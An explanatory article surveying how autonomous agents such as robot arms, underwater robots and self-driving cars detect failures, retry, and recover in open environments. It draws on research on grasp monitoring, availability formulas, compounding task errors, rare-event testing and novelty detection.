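# How autonomous agents fail and recover in open environments

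## What failure and recovery mean for an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Robots, driverless cars and programs that operate other software are examples. Designers can make such a system dependable in a setting they control, such as a fenced factory cell. But in homes, on public roads and in forests, it encounters objects and events that nobody planned for, and sooner or later it drops something, gets stuck or loses track of where it is. Research on recovery studies how the agent detects that something has gone wrong, what it tries, and when it stops or calls a person. This research comes from robotics, automated planning and older work on keeping computer servers running.

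If a robot arm drops a cup on the way to a table, software that tracks only the arm's motion will still open the empty fingers above the table and log the job as done. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), which describes software that lets a general-purpose AI model operate robots, records a similar case. A toy block slid onto the table while the right arm was carrying it, but the motion command still returned "completed". The final gap between the fingers was zero, which showed that they were holding nothing. The model marked the block as lost, kept its record that another block was already in place, and finished the task with the left arm, which was nearer.

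Once the robot has detected the loss, it needs a rule for trying again. In *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring*, Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub (2026) added a monitor to a mobile robot arm without changing its grasping software. The monitor reads the gripper's effort and closure and sorts each grasp into one of six outcomes: success, empty, slip, weak, stall or timeout. After an empty grasp, the robot tries once more, and if the second grasp is also empty, it asks the user what to do. After a slip, a weak grip, a stall or a timeout, it ends the attempt by default, so it would not try again to pick up a dropped cup.

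In controlled tests, the monitor caught 43 of 50 empty grasps and labelled 5 of 50 good grasps as empty. At those rates, even perfect regrasping could recover at most 86% of empty grasps, because the rest would never trigger a second attempt, and one good grasp in ten would trigger an unnecessary one. When Wang and colleagues switched retries off, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, against 10 of 10 for the full system, but ten trials are too few to show a real difference. The robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the monitor and 4 of 10 without the image processing that singles out the requested object.

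### Fault, failure, harm and recovery

People confuse these terms in everyday speech and in some research. A *fault* is a defect or disturbance that can cause a failure, such as a worn fingertip, a dirty lens or a wrong map. A *failure* is the event in which the agent stops doing what its task requires, in this case when the cup leaves the fingers. *Harm* is injury or damage, which a failure may or may not cause. *Recovery* is what the agent or its helpers do after a failure to resume the task or reach a safe state. An *open environment* is a setting, such as a small kitchen, where nobody can list every possible object, event and change beforehand.

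A designer can reduce harm without making failures any rarer. *Failing Gracefully* takes the case of a household robot carrying hot water past a person. Its planner starts from the assumption that a failure will come and that nothing will detect it in time. For each position along a path, it considers the robot's body, the object it carries and the contents of that object, and computes

impact = probability of a harmful contact, given a failure at that moment × severity of that contact

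for every person or thing nearby. It adds the total, with a weight, to the ordinary cost of movement and looks for the cheapest path. The robot would then hold the bottle on the side away from the person, and would be just as likely to drop it. The probability estimate is crude (it measures how far the outlines of robot and object overlap in plan view), and the weight is a matter of judgement. The approach still has a place, because it covers failures that come too suddenly for any recovery.

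A failure also doesn't have to end the task. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed the reports of 445 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot. Two language models sorted the written narratives, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The study counts any departure from the plan as a "failure event", including changes forced by weather, so its definition is broader than the one above. By this definition, 192 dives (43%) had at least one failure event. Only 24 dives ended in an abort, and 421 of the 445 (95%) met their main scientific goals.

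### Robustness and recovery

Robustness is the ability to keep working through a disturbance without failing. Recovery begins after a failure. For example, a rubber fingertip that can grip a wet cup makes a robot arm more robust. A routine for picking up a dropped cup helps the arm recover, but doesn't prevent the cup from slipping again.

The same system can be much better at recovery than at robustness, or the reverse. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately in a set of simulated household tests. Recovery trials begin after something has already failed, such as a missed grasp or a cup tipped on its side. Robustness trials begin normally, and then a person interferes or the lighting changes. InternVLA-A1.5, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions), scored 23.2 out of 100 on recovery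 and 44.2 on robustness. Claude Code, a coding agent that wrote programs to drive the same robot, scored 44.2 on recovery and 17.1 on robustness. The tasks behind the two scores differ, so the gap within either system proves little. But if recovery and robustness were one skill, it would be hard to explain why each system beat the other on one of them. A likely reason is that a program has time to inspect the scene when a cup is lying on its side, but not when someone moves a coffee machine in the middle of pouring.

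Many authors use a third word, resilience, for the capacity to withstand disruption and recover from it. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, use it for teams of robots that overcome adverse conditions, including conditions outside the robots' model of the world. *One year in a forest* (2026), a field study of robot navigation in subarctic woodland, borrows its definitions of fragility, robustness and resilience from the mechanics of materials. It points out that resilience can be established only over a long period of recovery, so a short test will tend to miss it.

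### The recovery loop

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, survey robots that a general-purpose AI model directs, and they arrange the work on recovery in the order in which a robot needs it:

1. Detect that execution is failing.
2. Choose a response.
3. Act on it.
4. Decide which state to resume from.
5. Decide when to stop trying.

An agent can check for failure before, during or after an action, and the timing limits what the check can do. A check beforehand can only accept, reject or rank proposed actions. A check during the action can stop it. A check afterwards can use the whole record to look for the cause, but it comes too late to prevent the failure.

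The failure report then has to reach the component that picks the next action, a connection that is often missing. That component may choose from a fixed list (retry, adjust, replan), which is predictable, or ask a planner, which can produce responses that no designer specified. Either method can lead to a bad choice, so some systems check the response before running it.

Qin and colleagues note that a robot can use only the recovery actions its designers have provided. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) describes robot-arm software that revises its own routines and has a recovery routine for a lost grasp. A separate monitor detects the loss. The routine then combines basic moves, such as opening the gripper, backing away, lifting and looking again, and ends in a retry, a replan or an abort. If the object is no longer in view after the second look, the routine hands control back to the planner.

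A failed attempt usually leaves the scene half changed. The agent can continue from there and keep the progress it has made, as the Auriga system did when it left the placed block alone, or it can first restore a known state and start the step again. Restoring is cleaner if it is possible, but it takes time and can itself fail. The agent often has to choose between these options before it acts.

The stopping rule depends on why attempts fail. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But if the robot misjudges the cup's width in the same way every time, the third attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. This is *correlated failure*, in which one cause makes many attempts, or many agents, fail together. The evidence from grasping favours changing something before trying again. *GraRe* (2026), which presents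 a method for re-ranking possible grasps, reports tests in which a robot cleared objects from cluttered scenes. The robot tried again after 25 failed attempts, and 21 of those new attempts succeeded, though not necessarily on the same object. In one scene the robot lifted and lost a starfruit twice, then turned its grip by about 30 degrees, opened wider, and removed the fruit. *RoboHarn-Evo* has a similar rule that the robot should not repeat a physical recovery without new evidence when the state of the object or arm is uncertain.

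Agents without a good stopping rule waste a lot of time. Mao and colleagues measure "stagnation", the share of time an agent spends on repetitive, unproductive attempts or making no progress. In open-ended household scenarios, InternVLA-A1.5 on its own stagnated 88.3% of the time and went on to succeed at the same task after only 0.6% of its observable physical failures. When a coding agent planned, checked the results and called on InternVLA-A1.5 only for some movements, stagnation fell to 12.1% and this recovery rate rose, though only to 30.7%.

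### Kinds of disturbance

The appropriate response depends on the disturbance. Thierauf and Scheutz sort disturbances along six dimensions taken from a 2021 paper by Staley and Scheutz. Most of the examples below come from Thierauf and Scheutz's discussion of underwater and flying robots, but the moved coffee machine is one of the tests in RobotAgentBench.

| Dimension | Example | Consequence for recovery |
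|---|---|---|
| Transient or permanent | A radio link that drops out and returns; a dead thruster | Waiting can cure the link, never the thruster |
| Impactless or impactful | An added sensor whose drag made Sentry's track wander at higher speeds | The dive went on, and the crew planned slower ones afterwards |
| Predictable or unpredictable | A thunderstorm on a drone's route; a person moving the coffee machine during pouring | A planner can route around the storm; only a check during the action catches the moved machine |
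| Detectable or undetectable | Fingers that close fully on nothing; a wrong map that fits everything the cameras have shown so far | Nothing starts the recovery loop in the case of the map |
| Avoidable or unavoidable | A power channel that overloads the electrical system whenever it is on; an ocean current | The planner can leave the channel off, but has to correct for the current |
| Mitigable or unmitigable | One failed thruster out of several; navigation errors that nobody can correct from the surface | A changed controller can offset the thruster; the navigation errors end the dive |

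These properties depend on both the disturbance and the robot. An arm that measures the gap between its fingers can detect a dropped cup, but an arm without that measurement may not, so adding a sensor can make an undetectable disturbance detectable. The dimensions also omit whether a disturbance is targeted, meaning that an adversary is behind it, which Prorok and colleagues do consider. An adversary can wait for the robot to recover and then strike again in the same way. Duration matters too. *One year in a forest* places short disturbances and long-lasting stressors at two ends of one scale, and a routine that copes with a single branch across the lens may not help against a winter of snow.

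### Availability and recovery-oriented computing

Engineers who run computer systems have a standard way to weigh rarer failures against faster repair. Availability, A, is the fraction of time for which a system is able to do its job:

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a working system runs before it fails. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the system works again, including the time it takes anyone to notice. A machine that runs for 100 hours between failures and needs 1 hour of repair has an availability of 100/101, or 99.0%. Halving the repair time raises availability to 100/100.5, or 99.5%. Doubling the time between failures has the same effect (200/201), because availability depends only on the ratio of MTTR to MTTF. Over a year, either change cuts downtime from about 87 hours to about 44.

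In the early 2000s, David Patterson, Armando Fox, George Candea and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford based a design programme called recovery-oriented computing on this formula. Most earlier work had tried to raise MTTF. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that hardware, software and human failures were inevitable in internet services and that designers should focus on repair. The project's overview, *Recovery Oriented Computing*, called such failures "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved" and reported that operator error was the leading cause of outages at internet sites. Fox's summary, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, adds that the best availability achieved in practice, 99.999% in the US telephone network, allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A service cannot stay within that limit if a person has to take part in every decision.

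Ease of measurement was another reason to focus on recovery. Stanford University's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003), a student project page, observes that engineers can measure MTTR directly, whereas an MTTF may run to 120 years, longer than anyone can test. To support fast recovery, designers isolated components so that one failure would not spread, kept spares ready, built programs in parts that could restart separately, gave operators a way to undo mistakes, and caused failures on purpose to check that recovery worked.

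Much of this carries over to robots, starting with the arithmetic. For a robot with a task to finish, the natural measure is the share of tasks it completes. Tasks are lost at a rate equal to the share that run into a failure multiplied by the share of those that do not recover. For Sentry that is 43% × 12.5%, or 5.4% of dives, and halving either factor would halve the losses. (The recoveries include many in which the crew stepped in.)

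Restarting works less well for a robot than for a server. A server's damaged state is in memory, and a restart replaces it with a state the designers know to be good. Restarting a robot's software leaves the cup where it fell. If the cup has broken and there is no other, the robot is in what planning researchers call a *dead end*, a state from which no available action leads to the goal, and there is no finite average recovery time to put into the formula. Retrying is also safer for a server, which can usually repeat a request for a web page without changing anything, while a second grasp may push the cup off the counter. Deliberately rehearsing failures costs more too when each rehearsal may break a gripper. The formula also counts every hour out of service the same, wherever the machine is, even though a car stopped in a traffic lane obstructs everyone behind it, while a server that is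 down keeps its own users waiting.

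## Can failure be avoided in an open environment?

According to several arguments, an agent in an open environment will eventually fail, however well it is designed. Failure is likely on long tasks because the chance of error accumulates with each step, but better components and better recovery can make it less likely. Arguments about unforeseen events are harder to answer, because designers can't build a safeguard against something nobody has thought of.

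### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent must get all of them right, and it succeeds at each with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Recovery changes this a great deal. If the agent recovers from 90% of its failed steps, only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all steps end in a lasting failure. Success per step is then 0.999 and success over the whole task is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. More generally, if p is the chance that a step fails, r is the share of failed steps from which the agent recovers, and n is the number of steps,

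task success = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

Recovering from 90% of failures has the same effect as making every step ten times less likely to fail. Success still declines as tasks get longer. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, it falls to 37% over 1,000 steps, the same as over 100 steps without recovery. The agent also can't recover from failures it doesn't detect. Wang and colleagues' grasp monitor limits recovery to 86% of failures, and at that rate success over 100 steps would be at most 87%.

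All of this assumes that steps fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose one run in ten begins with a badly calibrated camera. In those runs the robot gets each step right with probability 0.90, and in the others it never fails. Its average success rate per step is still 0.99, but it completes 90% of its tasks rather than 37%, because all the failures occur in the runs with the bad camera. Recovery is also harder in those runs, since every retry relies on the same camera.

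Dependence between steps can also make agents fail long tasks more often than the formula predicts, for instance if one error makes the next more likely. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had language models follow a hidden chain of links, where each lookup revealed only the next link. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, reached the end of 87% of the eight-link chains. If the steps were independent, it would have completed 76% of the sixteen-link chains, but it completed only 13%. The models are old, the task is artificial, and Mittal's projections for longer tasks don't follow from the paper's own formula, so the result shows only how inaccurate the independence assumption can be.

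The data on software tasks is better. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He modelled agents as having a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, and this fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and an agent is 99% reliable only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

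Ord withdrew this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where a more flexible curve suggested that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half its tasks and a 50% chance for the other half. On average it completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A constant 70% chance per hour would give only 24% at four hours, so the agent seems to become less likely to fail as it works, even though its hourly chance of failure on each task never changes.

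Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In METR's data, Zhao found no sign that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested that the rate rises at least part of the time. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and its conclusions rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Whether the rate rises or falls during a task is therefore unsettled. Performance at high reliability is also unsettled. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data similarly well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

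Compounding is a reason to expect failures on long tasks, but it doesn't make them inevitable, because designers can improve both p and r. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, compared failed runs by GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

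### Conditions nobody listed

An agent plans with a description of when its actions work, and that description is always incomplete. In 1980, the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However long the list becomes, anyone can think of a further condition. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

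McCarthy also proposed circumscription, a way to reason without listing every possible obstacle. A program assumes that nothing prevents an action except the obstacles that its facts imply, and it withdraws the conclusion if a new fact contradicts it. This lets the program make usable plans from short descriptions. A plan can still fail because of an obstacle that nobody mentioned, such as a leak in a boat, so the program also needs some way to detect the problem.

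Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes the gap between a system's model and the world with four nested "universes":

- The *task* universe is the set of situations that the task itself involves.
- The *modelled* universe is everything the system can represent.
- The *known* universe is everything its designers know about.
- The *possible* universe is everything that could happen, and presumably has no limit.

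Many systems can represent little beyond their task. Dietterich's example is an insect classifier for judging the health of streams. It learned to identify 54 groups of insects from photographs with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also picks up leaves and rubbish. In a simple test, the classifier had an error rate of about 20% when distinguishing new kinds of insects from the 54 groups, which made it unusable in the field. Entomologists already knew about the other insects, so the problem was a gap between what the system modelled and what people knew, and the designers could reduce it with more data.

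Designers can't plan for every hazard an agent might meet in an open environment. Conventional safety engineering defines the conditions of use, lists the known hazards, sets a safety margin for each, and then looks for the best controller that respects those margins. A hazard missing from the list gets no margin. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards, while a car without a human driver has to deal with an open world.

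### Uncertainty without probabilities

A designer might reserve a probability for the missing events, such as 1% for "something else". In 1921, two economists independently questioned whether such a number always has a basis. Sunstein (2024) recalls in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty from measurable risk, and that John Maynard Keynes wrote of matters for which no calculable probability exists. Sunstein uses *Knightian uncertainty* for outcomes that people can imagine but can't assign a probability to. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, extend the term to outcomes that nobody imagined.

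Lehman and colleagues criticize reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard mathematics assumes that the agent will work in the same world it trained in, so the model has no place for unforeseen events, even as improbable ones. They give the example of an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. When it comes across an unknown variety that resembles the edible ones, its neural network will still produce an answer, but the sensible choice is to leave the mushroom alone because it is new.

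The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, holding that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that some events aren't conceivable beforehand. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who observe that nobody could give odds on the invention of the wheel without already having invented it. Friedman can still say that an agent behaves *as if* it had such probabilities. But reliability requires the probabilities to be roughly accurate, and we can't check them for an event outside anyone's experience.

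Formal theory can partly account for such events. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models an agent whose awareness of its world grows over repeated episodes. The paper limits the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, and this limit is competitive with those for methods designed for settings without unknown unknowns. But a limit on total regret still allows a loss the first time something new appears, and a robot that falls down a staircase may be too damaged to try again.

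Lehman and colleagues still see value in preparation, because some choices hold up better than others under almost any surprise. For example, carrying reserve fuel costs an airline a little money on an ordinary day but gives the plane more options if its destination airport closes for any reason. Their definition of robustness in unforeseeable situations therefore includes failing gracefully as well as succeeding.

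### Large fleets and rare events

An event that happens once in a million trips would probably never affect a given car, but a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week would encounter it every two weeks on average, or about 26 times a year. If it were a thousand times rarer, the average interval would be about 38 years. An event that is rare on any one trip can therefore be likely across a large fleet, unless its rate is low enough to make it unlikely within the fleet's lifetime.

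These averages assume that the events are independent, but in a citywide power cut, every car meets dead traffic lights at the same time. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that a 98% success rate is not so good across 1,000 cars. It leaves 20 cars in trouble at once, possibly all needing the same few helpers.

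Can road testing show that serious failures are rare enough? Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, concluded that test driving alone can't do so for deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Their best-known figure takes a few lines to derive. If fatal crashes occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

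e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a developer needs a test that a car with that rate would pass only 5% of the time. So e^(−λn) must equal 0.05, which gives n = −ln(0.05)/λ, or roughly 3/λ. The human benchmark in the report, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives it, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and therefore

n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

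without a single death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need about twelve and a half years. If one fatal crash occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Larger fleets have weakened one part of this argument. If the average trip were five miles, a fleet making 500,000 trips a week would cover 275 million miles in just over two years. But it would cover them after release, with passengers on board, which Kalra and Paddock wanted to avoid. The calculation also assumes that the cars, their software and the roads stay the same throughout, but developers keep updating the software. Even if nobody were killed over that distance, the result would show only that the cars kill people no more often than human drivers do.

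Another response is to focus testing on the situations most likely to cause failure. When one car follows another, most combinations of distance and speed are uneventful. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* asks whether testers can concentrate on the few in which sudden braking would cause a crash, while still estimating how often those occur in normal use. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, presents such a method for simulations. These methods can greatly reduce the miles of testing needed, but their estimates leave out any event that the simulator cannot represent.

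The missing events may matter because of how surprises are distributed. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if the distribution is heavy-tailed, developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. The invented numbers below compare two worlds in which a car encounters surprises equally often.

| | A few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
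|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| How often any surprise occurs | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 10,000 miles |
| Kinds encountered in a million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises remaining after perfect fixes | Almost none | 99.99% |

If the tail is heavy, the team could fix everything it saw and hardly change the car's safety. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares this to estimating lottery prizes from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly not contain the grand prize, which matters most but has odds of about 1 in 292 million. Some surprises are strange objects. The head of the self-driving company May Mobility gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Others are ordinary things in an unfamiliar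 combination. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if someone is leaning on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round.

The table exaggerates the problem because it assumes that each fix handles only one kind of surprise. A car that learns to slow down around any unfamiliar object can handle thousands of kinds of surprise with one fix. Koopman accepts that such generalisation helps, and says the practical question is whether developers can handle enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks they are at least a decade away from doing so. His estimate is a judgement about how heavy the tail of rare cases is and how well fixes generalise, and neither argument settles these.

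### Accidents in well-run organisations

Sociologists had a similar dispute about nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Charles Perrow argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways that operators can't anticipate or see. The other is tight coupling, in which each event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device also adds interactions.

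Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which ran complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. In 1999, Karl Weick and colleagues described the habits of such organisations. Staff assume that the system has failure modes nobody has seen yet, and they treat near misses as symptoms of problems in the system. They resist simple explanations, watch current operations closely and practise recovering from errors. In a crisis, authority passes to whoever can solve the problem, whatever their rank.

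The two schools disagree more about whether harm can be avoided than about whether failure can. The high-reliability school doesn't claim that its organisations avoid errors, and much of what it admires is skill at containing them, so a single accident doesn't refute it. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he gave no rate for his normal accidents and a long safe record therefore can't refute him. His two properties are still useful for comparing robots. An arm that drops a cup is loosely coupled because it can usually stop and look, while a car in fast traffic has very little time to respond. The habits of reliable crews are also hard to build into a machine. In 2024 Dietterich observed that only people were detecting and compensating for disturbances to the wider system around an AI system, which includes controllers, safety monitors and update teams.

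Efficient design creates a further weakness. Jean Carlson and John Doyle used the phrase "robust yet fragile" for systems that engineering or evolution has tuned to a particular set of disturbances. In one of their models, a forest manager places firebreaks where sparks usually land. The forest then loses few trees to ordinary fires, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a large area that has no breaks. Dietterich applies the idea to engineered systems in general, arguing that optimising for cost or weight pushes a design towards the edge of what works, where a small change in conditions can cause a new kind of failure. Such optimisation removes margins like the airliner's fuel reserve, because they look like waste until something unexpected happens.

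### The case that failure can be avoided

Designers can make the environment less open. A fence around a factory robot keeps out most of what the robot can't handle. Self-driving cars have an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather and times in which they are approved to work. Narrowing this domain removes whole classes of failure but makes the car less useful. The car can still meet conditions outside its domain. For example, a car approved only for dry roads may encounter rain even in a desert, and it then has to notice the rain and stop somewhere safe.

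Engineers can also prove that a system will never do certain things, provided that some stated assumptions hold. Take a car moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration b. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b)

At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is about 26 metres. If the sensors reliably detect every stationary obstacle within 40 metres, the car will never hit one at that speed. The proof covers any stationary obstacle, including disco balls and objects that don't exist yet. On ice, braking might fall to 2 metres per second squared, and the car would then need 64 metres to stop. The theorem would still be true, but the guarantee would no longer apply because the assumption about braking would be false. Relying on a few assumptions is still considerably better than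 relying on an endless list of hazards, because the car can monitor grip and visibility while it drives. But somebody has to think of the assumptions, and the qualification problem applies to them too.

A more recent approach to avoiding failure is to give agents broader knowledge. Dietterich argues that foundation models, large neural networks trained on very wide collections of data, have made the modelled universe almost as large as the known one. Such a model may never have seen a Onewheel, a motorised board with a single wheel, but it should have the visual features to represent one and distinguish it from familiar objects. Dietterich adds that the learned knowledge may be unreliable, and methods for recognising novelty still miss some new objects. Lehman and colleagues concede that the failures of current models keep changing, so examples from 2024 or 2025 prove little about later systems.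 Newer tests suggest, though, that broad knowledge is not yet enough to make agents act dependably. The coding agent in the RobotAgentBench tests runs on a foundation model, and it performed poorly when a person interfered or the lighting changed.

Finally, an agent can fail without harming anyone. The underwater robot Sentry met its main goals on nearly all its dives despite frequent failure events. That is good enough for many purposes, and requiring zero failures would have prevented the dives. Koopman objects that a dangerous failure is still a safety problem even if nobody is in the way. Suppose a failure injures someone one time in a hundred. A fleet with 26 such failures a year will go most years without an injury, but will still average one about every four years. A record of harmless failures is reassuring only if something reliable, such as low speed or a successful recovery, made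 them harmless.

### The sense in which failure is unavoidable

These arguments support the conclusion that if an agent works for long enough, or in enough copies, in an environment where unanticipated events can occur, its designers should expect some failures, including kinds they did not foresee. The designers also can't establish beforehand how rare the unforeseen failures will be, because both tests and proofs depend on someone's account of what might happen. No theorem guarantees this conclusion, which is about open environments as we find them. The arguments also don't show that an agent must fail at a particular task or fail often. Designers can prevent any specific failure that they have identified and are willing to devote resources to preventing, and they can make the total failure rate very low.

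Recovery is still possible, because the effects of failures vary much less than their causes. A cup can slip from a robot arm's grip because of grease, a worn fingertip, a sudden push or something nobody has thought of, but in every case the fingers end up empty. An arm that checks whether it is still holding the cup can respond without knowing why the cup slipped, as long as the check works.

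## Detecting a failure

Recovery starts with a *failure detector*, a component that checks whether execution is failing, either before, during or after an action. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A detector can miss a failure or raise a *false alarm* about an action that would have succeeded. A more sensitive threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms.

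### What a check can catch, and when

Before a robot picks up a cup of water to carry it to a table, it can compare the planned grasp with the camera image and reject the grasp if its fingers would hit the tap. This kind of check matters most for irreversible actions, such as pouring. But it relies on a prediction, so it can't catch a wet handle that looks dry, or a person who bumps the arm later. Its false alarms are also hard to study, because nobody finds out whether a rejected action would have worked.

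While the arm moves, the robot can check constraints (the cup is upright and still between the fingers) and progress (the cup is getting closer to the table). These checks catch slips, collisions and jams, but they have to be fast. A cup that falls from 75 centimetres hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a check that takes a second can detect the fall only after it has happened. Progress is also hard to judge in the middle of a task, because a slow robot can look the same as a stuck one.

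Afterwards, the robot can look at the table and see whether the cup is there. The scene is usually still by then, so the robot can take several seconds to run a large model or look from a second camera angle. An outcome check can catch a failure that every earlier check missed, but it covers only what somebody thought to check. If the arm knocked over a glass on the way, a program that looks only for the cup will still record a success.

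### Is the input unfamiliar?

One approach is to check whether the agent's input resembles its training data. If it doesn't, the input is *out-of-distribution*, which is a reason to distrust what the agent does next.

Dietterich traces an early version to Dean Pomerleau's 1992 work on NavLab, a self-driving van. Its neural network took in a picture of the road and produced a steering angle and a copy of the picture. The network had learned to copy only the kinds of road it trained on, so if the copy differed greatly from the original, the scene was probably unfamiliar and the steering angle was suspect. The method depends on limiting the network's capacity, because a network with too much learns to compress pictures in general and copies unfamiliar scenes just as well. Dietterich remarks that very few people can get the modern versions to work.

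Another method measures how far the new input is from the nearest training examples. Engineers usually compare *features*, the numbers that a network computes from an image just before it gives its answer. Researchers compare such methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen novel input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a test that Dietterich cites, which used small photographs of 80 known and 20 new kinds of object, two outlier detectors working on features had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.44.

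A simpler score did better, at 0.72. To classify an image, a network computes a *logit* for each class k,

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the image and wⱼₖ is the weight of that feature for class k. The network picks the class with the highest logit. The *maximum-logit score* uses the size of that highest logit as well, and treats the image as novel if it is low.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that a low maximum logit can indicate a new class because the network fails to find features it knows, not because it detects new ones. In one of their networks, images of known classes activated about 10 features above a set level, and images of new classes about 6. To find out which features depended on the main object in each picture, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. Across 857 images of new classes, almost all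 the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit. The hypothesis also predicts that maximum logit will beat a distance measure that weighs all features in the same way for every class. On five sets of images, maximum logit had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the distance measure.

If the hypothesis is right, these detectors fail in predictable ways. Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings, which gets a high logit despite the wings because it has all the features the network uses to recognize an elephant. By the same reasoning, a robot's detector might accept a cracked cup as familiar. An image that contains both a familiar and a novel object will also tend to pass, although scoring each object separately would help. Hiding part of a familiar object removes familiar features and can cause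 a false alarm. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

Novel things that closely resemble known ones are especially hard to detect. Networks tend to mistake them for known things with high confidence, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. Checking the network's confidence will therefore not solve the problem. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out more generally, in *Learning and the Unknown*, that a system can be confident about an unknown input. Training on more classes helps. When Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 80 extra classes as well as the 10 it had to recognise, its AUC for detecting new classes rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

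Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has a theoretical limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, generally no algorithm that trains only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every possible set of unfamiliar inputs, however much data it has. For example, a robot might train on photographs of cups, including plain white ones. In one kitchen every white cylinder is a cup, and in another most of them are candles. Because the training photographs are the same in both cases, the robot applies the same rule in both kitchens, and that rule must be poor in at least one of them.

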